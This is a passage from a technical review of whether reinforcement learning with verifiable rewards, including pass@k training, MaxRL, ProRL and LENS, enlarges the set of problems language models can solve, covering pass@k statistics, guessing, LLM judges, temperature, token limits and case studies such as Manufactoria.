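Extrapolating pass@k from fewer than k attempts is unreliable. After 256 attempts, a problem with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0.00001 will probably both show no success. With 4,096 attempts, the model would solve the first 98% of the time and the second 4% of the time. Yang fitted statistical models to 256 attempts per problem and predicted the gap between five trained models and their base at k = 4,096. The best predictions had the wrong sign for two of the five, though the wide error ranges included the true values.

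### Guesses and CoT-Pass@K

With many attempts at a problem, a model can reach the right answer by guessing as well as by solving it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems with only about 30 different answers in the test set, and it reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves for this reason.

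Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, increased Qwen3-4B's attempts at each AIME 2025 problem from 1,024 to 13,312. The model then gave correct final answers to some problems it had previously failed. GPT-5 compared the reasoning behind these answers with written solutions and judged it invalid, so the extra attempts had added only guesses.

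Checking the reasoning by hand gives a better picture of the base model's successes. Yue and colleagues read the correct attempts at problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for five of six on AIME 2024. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports mostly valid reasoning in a random sample of correct answers. These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains most rare successes, but six AIME problems are too few to estimate what share of them it explains.

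*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its final answer is correct and a language model judge approves the reasoning. The metric is otherwise estimated in the same way as pass@k.

Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version trained with DAPO, on ordinary pass@k as k grew. But the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

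The judge's mistakes also matter more at large budgets. Suppose a model guesses the correct answer in 1% of attempts and the judge rejects half of these guesses. The judge then approves a guess in 0.5% of attempts, so the chance of at least one approved guess in 1,024 attempts is 99%. Even if the judge rejects nine guesses in ten, the chance is still 64%.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judges by inserting errors into 720 correct solutions. The table gives the share of these altered solutions that each judge accepted. The last column gives the results for the judge that Wen and colleagues used.

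| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed within the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on the judges' approval, so their approval is poor evidence that every step is right. The two larger judges reacted strongly to a wrong final answer, but less so when the reasoning repeated it. The test does not show that the judges would approve an outright guess, because a lenient reader might treat one altered number as a slip.

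In the same study, pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The judge therefore still affected scores for Qwen2.5, the family that Wen and colleagues tested. Their result may reflect better reasoning after training, but we don't know why the judge rejected the base model's answers. Programming problems largely avoid this difficulty, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

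### Temperature, token limits and contamination

*Temperature* is a sampling parameter that the logits are divided by before the softmax. High values spread probability over more tokens and low values concentrate it, so changing the temperature changes p on every problem without any training.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how the success rate p changes with temperature for four models on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, typically with 1,500 attempts per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On almost every problem, p had a single peak, but the best temperature differed between problems. Any fixed temperature fell about 10% short of the best mixture of temperatures for at least some numbers of attempts. Choosing one temperature to suit the number of attempts recovered much of the difference.

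Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy, much as a lower temperature would, so when two models are compared at the same temperature, one may be further from its best setting. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Lower entropy therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though the temperature that matches entropy need not be the one that maximises pass@k.

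Temperature also changes which problems count as solvable. In experiments by Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, Qwen3-4B solved 60% of AIME 2025 with 1,024 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.6. Combining results from temperatures between 0 and 1.2 raised this to 73%, or four more problems. The combination used about 12 times as many attempts, but a similar number of attempts at one temperature added no valid solutions.

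Some of these differences could still be luck. The model solved one problem twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. Even if p were 0.002 at both temperatures, there would be a 13% chance that all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 would fail.

Token limits can also distort the comparison, because an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer scores zero. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 31% of the base model's attempts and 12% of the trained model's reached the limit before giving an answer. At 32,000 tokens, the shares fell to 6% and 0.4%. The base model overtook the trained one at the highest limit but never at the lowest.

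The effect of contamination, where a model has seen test problems during training, depends on when the model saw them. If the problems were in the original training text, the base model may recall a solution after enough attempts, so its pass@k overstates what it can work out. Wen and colleagues raise this possibility for MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and give more weight to AIME 2025, which appeared after Qwen2.5. If the problems were in the reinforcement learning data, only the model trained on that data benefits. Testing on new problems avoids both effects.

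### When two curves cross

Much of the debate about expansion rests on graphs in which the trained model leads at small k and the base model overtakes it at large k. Yue and colleagues published many such graphs. But a crossing may be noise, because at large k the difference often depends on a few hard problems.

Separate error bars at each k do not settle this. The estimates for k = 100 and k = 101 use the same attempts and are almost identical, and a crossing is a claim about at least two points on the curve. Yang therefore tests the whole curve of differences,

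D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model.

The method works as follows:

1. For each problem, estimate the difference at every k from the same attempts.
2. Simulate the noise by multiplying each problem's deviation from the average by a random number. The same number applies at every k, which preserves the link between neighbouring points.
3. Repeat this 4,000 times and find a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time.
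4. Accept a crossing only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

Yang applied this to nine public models, each paired with its base, at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. The estimated curves crossed in six pairs, but only one crossing passed the test. It was for a 7B model from the SimpleRL-Zoo collection, and its band fell below zero by less than 0.1 percentage points. No crossing passed after correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence, including the 7B model.

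These tests used different problems from the original graphs, and a failed test does not prove that the curves never cross. For ProRL-1.5B, Yang estimated that a test using 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each would confirm a real crossing of the expected size only 14% of the time.

A cleaner comparison, on 1,060 competition problems with duplicates of the training data removed, did find crossings. It allowed 128 attempts per problem and up to 32,000 tokens. DeepScaleR-1.5B led its base by 7.6 points at k = 1 and trailed it by 2.0 at k = 128. For ProRL-1.5B, the lead was 11.4 points and the deficit 2.1. Both crossings passed the test, but there was none for either of two 7B models. The problems date from 2024 or earlier, so the base models may have seen some of them in pretraining.

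### What would a convincing test contain?

If a developer claims that training raised p from below 0.1% to above 1% on a number of problems, the test should use problems written after both models' training data were collected. The answers should be hard to guess, as with programs that must pass thorough tests or proofs checked by machine. The test also needs many problems. For a fixed total of about a million attempts, Yang estimates that 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each would have an 88% chance of detecting a loss like DeepScaleR's, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 attempts each.

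The base and trained models both need a token limit that they rarely reach, and each needs a temperature chosen on separate problems. The developer could use a first round of attempts to find candidate problems and then discard those attempts. In the second round, 3,000 failures on a problem with no successes would put the base model's success rate below about 0.1%. If the trained model's success rate were 1%, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. If the checker tests only the final answer, someone should read the reasoning behind the rare successes.

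Some candidates will pass by luck, so the developer should repeat the procedure with a new batch of base-model attempts in place of the trained model's. The number of "new" problems found this way is the number to expect without training. The developer should also count lost problems using the same procedure. Several training runs would show whether the gains are repeatable.

To check whether a gain comes only from more varied sampling, one can sample the base model at a higher temperature. If it then solves the same problems as often as the trained model, training has added nothing that raising the temperature could not. A comparison with a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, also at its best temperature, would show whether the gain comes from the pass@k objective or from reinforcement learning in general.

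A test like this could support the second claim. The third requires far more sampling, because ruling out a success probability above one in a million takes about three million failed attempts on each problem.

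## Do these methods enlarge the set of problems a model can solve?

The main experiments on pass@k training, MaxRL, negative reinforcement and LENS do not include a test like that. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary pass@1 training. When the original and trained models both get many attempts, the trained model often loses more problems than it gains. The clearest cases of models learning to solve new problems come from runs that gave them extra help, such as solutions written by a teacher model or partial credit for unfinished programs.

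### Ordinary training at large k

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared open models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with their base models, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. One trained model was nearly 30 points ahead at k = 1 and still fell behind as k increased.

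The researchers report the same pattern for programming, where guessing is much less of a concern. In mathematics, they read the base and trained models' rare correct answers and found the reasoning sound about equally often. The trained model had at least one valid solution for 23 of the 25 rarely solved problems they checked on GSM8K and four of the six on AIME 2024. In one run, pass@1 kept rising during training while pass@256 fell.

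The reversal may be less universal than these graphs suggest, since Yang's stricter test confirmed only some apparent crossings.

Yue and colleagues also measured the gap between a trained model's pass@1 and its base model's pass@256. The gap stayed large under all six algorithms they tried, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. A better method could therefore raise pass@1 a lot just by improving on problems the base model already solves occasionally.

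### Problems kept, gained and lost

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues counted the problems solved by both the base model and the trained model (kept), only by the trained model (gained), and only by the base model (lost). Both models had the same number of attempts at each problem. That number was between 1,024 and 16,384, depending on the benchmark, except for OLMo-2, where it was 256.

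| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

If training had changed nothing, a problem that only one of the two models solved would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains are far too uneven for chance to explain, but chance could explain the smaller differences for Phi-4 and OLMo-2.

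Many of the kept problems became much easier. On one family of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded in 96% of single attempts and its base model in 12%, though both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL succeeded in 28% of single attempts and the base model in 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% of the puzzles and ProRL 30%.

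Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, once with DAPO and once by supervised training on worked solutions. With 256 attempts per problem, the DAPO model solved fewer problems than the base model on four of six benchmarks, while the supervised model solved at least as many as the base model on all six. On Minerva, the DAPO model did better than the supervised model on the first attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but much worse with 256 attempts (55.2% against 66.9%). The starting model and dataset therefore did not make DAPO's losses inevitable, although DAPO had to find solutions without the worked examples used in supervised training.

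### Why rare successes disappear

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's success rate. The losses fell mainly among problems that the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate between about 0.2% and 10%. Zhou used separate base-model attempts for sorting and scoring, so one lucky success could not both put a problem in this band and count as a solution that training later lost.

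Groups in which every attempt fails cannot directly cause these losses, because GRPO makes no update from them. Zhou attributes the losses to updates from other problems, which change the same parameters and can make a rare correct solution even rarer before the model has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

A large k also makes such losses affect pass@k more than gains do. A problem with p = 0.01 has a pass@256 of 92%. That figure rises by 8 points if training makes the model solve the problem every time, but falls by 92 points if training leaves the model unable to solve it. It takes about twelve such gains to offset one loss, so average pass@256 can fall even when training raises the success rate on most of these problems.

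Zhou's remedy samples eight attempts per problem from the base model. If all eight fail, training replaces the GRPO update for that problem with a penalty for drifting from the base model's predictions. Across three training runs, this gave higher pass@1 and pass@256 than GRPO. It is almost the opposite of pass@k training or MaxRL, because it skips the GRPO update on most of the hard problems whose occasional successes those methods would reinforce more strongly. Zhou claims only that the method protects solutions the base model already had, not that it finds new ones.

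### Does every pass@1 gain have a price?

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* claims in its subtitle that training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve, but its proof covers only a simplified setting in which training changes how often the model picks each strategy from a fixed list.

Suppose strategy A always solves 80% of the problems and strategy B always solves the other 20%. A base model that uses A in 90% of its attempts and B in the rest has a pass@1 of 74% and a pass@16 of 96%. If training raises A's share to 99%, pass@1 rises to 79% and pass@16 falls to 83%. Every problem is still solvable, and either model would solve nearly all of them with 1,024 attempts, but the trained model needs about ten times as many attempts on the problems that require B.

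Training on pass@16 would move this model in the other direction, though neither objective gives it a new strategy. The best mix for pass@16 picks A about 52% of the time, which gives a pass@16 of almost 100% but a pass@1 of only 51%.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's subtitle. It applies only when each strategy is the only way, or nearly the only way, to solve some of the problems; being the best way is not enough. In the paper's counterexample, two specialist strategies are each best on one problem, and a generalist strategy is almost as good on both. Moving probability from the specialists to the generalist raises the average success rate by 17 points without lowering it on any problem. For pass@k to fall at large k, the hardest problems must also be solvable only by strategies whose overall success rate is below the base model's average.

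The theorem's most important assumption for this question is that the model can only choose from a fixed list of strategies. This assumption excludes learning a new strategy, so the theorem cannot rule out that reinforcement learning enlarges the set of problems a real language model can solve. It does give a good account of how training can make a model lose the ability to solve some problems.

### The 29 problems

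Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined problems that training seemed to have made solvable. When it always chose its most likely next token, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

This result was likely from the start, because the test used problems that the base model had failed in a single attempt. They were ordinary school word problems, on which the base model's average pass@1 was 23.5% and its pass@8 was already 78%. The test shows why one failure before training and one success after it are not enough to call a problem newly solvable. But it included no problems that were really hard for the base model, so it could not have detected an expansion in the set of problems the model can solve.

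Du and colleagues also examined a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Short training mainly strengthened features for layout, such as step breaks and the markers around a final answer. Artificially adding these features to the base model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy without regard to format changed much less, but another 2,000 training steps raised it from 30.0% to 40.8%. This suggests that early gains can be mostly presentation and that better reasoning takes longer, though a rise in single-attempt accuracy could still be sharpening.

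### Manufactoria

The strongest case of expansion uses problems that a model is unlikely to have seen before. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned the old puzzle game Manufactoria into a small programming language with its own syntax. A program in this language sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, and automatic tests check the result. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

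Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of 0% on this family of puzzles. After training on 742 puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles. If the base model made 128 attempts at each test puzzle, its 12,800 failures imply an average success probability below about 0.02%. With 128 failures on a single problem, the upper bound would be 2.3%.

Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress on these puzzles. The model first solved them after a warm-up that rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. That reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with hardly any complete solutions. Sun and colleagues then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts passed every test, and then the success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

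So the run started with a different reward and used an unchanged right-or-wrong reward in its long second stage. Each step had 768 attempts, so at a success rate of 0.1%, about half the steps would contain at least one success, which is enough for GRPO to learn from. Giving rare successes more weight might shorten this stage, but Sun and colleagues used ordinary GRPO. When they put earlier successes back into later groups, the jump came sooner but improvement afterward was slower.

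Staged training data could replace partial credit. A model trained first on basic puzzles, then on a family about matching colour patterns, went on to master HAS. When the middle stage was instead about comparing numbers written in colours, which was about as hard, the model's success rate on HAS was low. On PREPEND, a harder family, even partial credit never led to a complete solution.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues used only the pass-or-fail reward to train the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model needed no warm-up because it could already solve a few of the basic problems. Around step 200, its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70%. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, such as a moving box with gravity, up from near zero before training. It still failed on problems that needed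 a different kind of insight, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly. These scores are averages over only four runs, so the near-zero starting scores do not show how the base model would do with many attempts.

### Teacher solutions and curriculum training

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues reported that their method enlarged the set of problems a model could solve on standard mathematics benchmarks. The method has three rounds of training. In each round, they draw 256 attempts per training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solves. They then train the model on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model wrote for such problems, and finish with ordinary GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

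They applied it to five models and tested each on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The base models had 538 failures, counting a problem once for each model that did not solve it in 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these. The published totals imply that they also failed on 38 problems they had solved before, so gains outnumbered losses by about six to one. With ProRL, losses outnumbered gains by almost four to one.

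The teacher's solutions probably supplied the first successes on the hardest problems. Cai and colleagues compare the base model, ordinary training and the full method, but they don't include a run that used only the teacher's solutions, so we can't say how much reinforcement learning added.

Some of the base scores look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved only 10% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 53%. The DeepSeek model's answers may have hit a length limit or failed a format check, and a few tidy solutions from a teacher could fix either problem without teaching it any new mathematics. The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is less open to this objection, but its pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, while the paper counts 86. The true expansion may therefore be well below what the total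 of 226 suggests.

### ProRL

NVIDIA's ProRL runs reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, aiming for larger gains. It uses GRPO with dynamic sampling and a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which it periodically replaces with the current model. Its supporters cite it as evidence that long training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

Wu and colleagues' counts partly support this. Of the 48 problems that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On three families of puzzles, an earlier version of the model stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts tested. But ProRL-1.5B-v2 also lost 113 problems outside mathematics and 62 within it, so the set of problems it could solve shrank overall.

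These counts compare finished models, so they don't show what produced the first successes. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that it is hard to tell what causes gains from large, mixed training sets. Easier puzzles in such a set could have prepared the model for harder ones, even if no one planned it.

One measurement suggests that ProRL's gains were close to what the base model could already do. Wu and colleagues used perplexity to measure how predictable the base model found DeepSeek-R1's solutions to olympiad problems, with lower values meaning more predictable. Perplexity was 1.17 for problems that only the base model solved, 1.41 for those that only ProRL solved, and 1.62 for those that neither solved. The 1.41 figure comes from fewer than ten problems.

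### The comparison for each method

None of these cases used pass@k training, MaxRL, negative reinforcement or LENS. The table shows to what extent the experiments on those methods compare the trained model with its base model.

| Method | Base model | Largest k | Better than the base there? | Newly solved problems counted in the main results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKPO | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | No base scores in the tables | Only training tasks solved on ARC-AGI-1, against ordinary training |
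| Pass@8 training (Barakat and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8 | Yes, 85.5% against 83.8% | Average scores only |
| MaxRL | Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 4B-Base | The high end of its pass@k curves | Yes, in 7 of 8 cases | No |
| Failures only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 256 | AIME 2025: yes, 53.3% against 46.7%. MATH and AMC: tied | No |
| Weighted REINFORCE | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 256 | AIME 2025: yes, 56.7% against 46.7%. MATH and AMC: slightly lower | No |
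| LENS | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-3B-Base | 16 | Compared with GRPO only | No |

These studies of pass@k training don't compare the trained model with the base model at large k. Walder and Karkhanis tested only up to 16 attempts. Takashiro and colleagues went up to 256, but they reported gains over PKPO rather than over the base model. Chen and colleagues used at most 32 attempts on their mazes and compared pass@k training with ordinary training. Barakat and colleagues' runs showed a real but small gain, which at k = 8 could come entirely from problems that the base model would have solved with a few more attempts.

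Qu and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether these methods enlarge the set of problems a model can solve. On their hard problems, pass@k training did worse than ordinary training, but they used PKPO without its baselines.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports the most encouraging comparison, because MaxRL usually stayed above the base model where GRPO fell below it. During training, MaxRL also produced at least one correct attempt for a larger share of problems than GRPO did, and the gap lasted as training continued. But this second result compares two trained models at 16 attempts per problem, so it is weak evidence of whether the base model could have solved the same problems with 1,000 attempts.

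Zhu and colleagues compared their models with the base model at k = 256, but expansion would have been hard to detect on these benchmarks. The base model already solved every AMC problem. On MATH, it tied with the model trained only on failures, which could mean that both solved the same problems or that the trained model gained and lost equal numbers of them. On AIME 2025, the model trained only on failures led by two problems. Qwen3-4B, whose gains came from an existing skill, showed no clear expansion at k = 64 either. Its pass@64 on MATH was 98.0% after training on failures, compared with 97.8% for the untrained model with thinking mode on.

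The evidence that LENS enlarges the set of problems a model can solve is weaker. Feng and colleagues found its largest gains on the two hardest levels of MATH, which fits their aim of learning from groups in which every attempt failed. However, their main results don't include scores for the models before training, and they stop at 16 attempts per problem.

### Less forgetting, greater reliability or new solutions?

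These results could mean that the methods only slow the loss of diversity that ordinary training causes. Training on failures fits this explanation well, since it kept entropy close to the base model's and mostly matched its pass@256. Much of MaxRL's advantage fits too, since on GSM8K it kept many problems at intermediate success probabilities, while GRPO and RLOO pushed most towards 0 or 1. A method that only preserves diversity will look better than GRPO at every large k, even if it never solves a problem that the base model cannot. Comparisons with GRPO alone, like those for LENS, therefore cannot show that a method enlarges the set of problems a model can solve.

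Pass@k training produced large pass@1 gains on ARC-AGI-1 and the text mazes, where ordinary training made little progress. Slower loss does not explain these gains. They fit better with a second reading, that the methods turn rare successes into reliable ones. TailRL's maze results also support this reading, because its lead over GRPO was largest when the starting model almost never found a shortest path.

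Greater reliability on individual steps can eventually expand the set of problems a model can solve. Suppose a problem needs three independent steps, and the model gets each one right 5% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 8,000 attempts, so a test with 1,000 attempts would usually record no successes. If training on simpler problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the full problem 73% of the time. The model could already perform each step occasionally, but before this training it would usually have failed the whole problem in any ordinary number of attempts. The bouncing-ball programs are the nearest experimental example, since practice on separate skills carried over to combinations of them.

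That experiment used ordinary GRPO, so it supports the mechanism but does not show that pass@k training or MaxRL makes that mechanism work better. Chen and colleagues trained models with a pass@k objective and then a pass@1 objective, but they did not check whether the final models solved problems that their base models could not solve with many attempts.

The third reading is that the methods reach solutions the base model would practically never produce. Manufactoria is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can do this, but training there needed partial credit or carefully chosen easier puzzles to begin. Cai and colleagues used a teacher. Pass@k training and MaxRL have no comparable source of first successes, because they make no update until the model samples a correct attempt. Negative reinforcement and LENS do learn from all-failed groups, but a penalty moves probability towards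 answers the model already favours. The results for these four methods can all be explained without assuming that the model reached new solutions.
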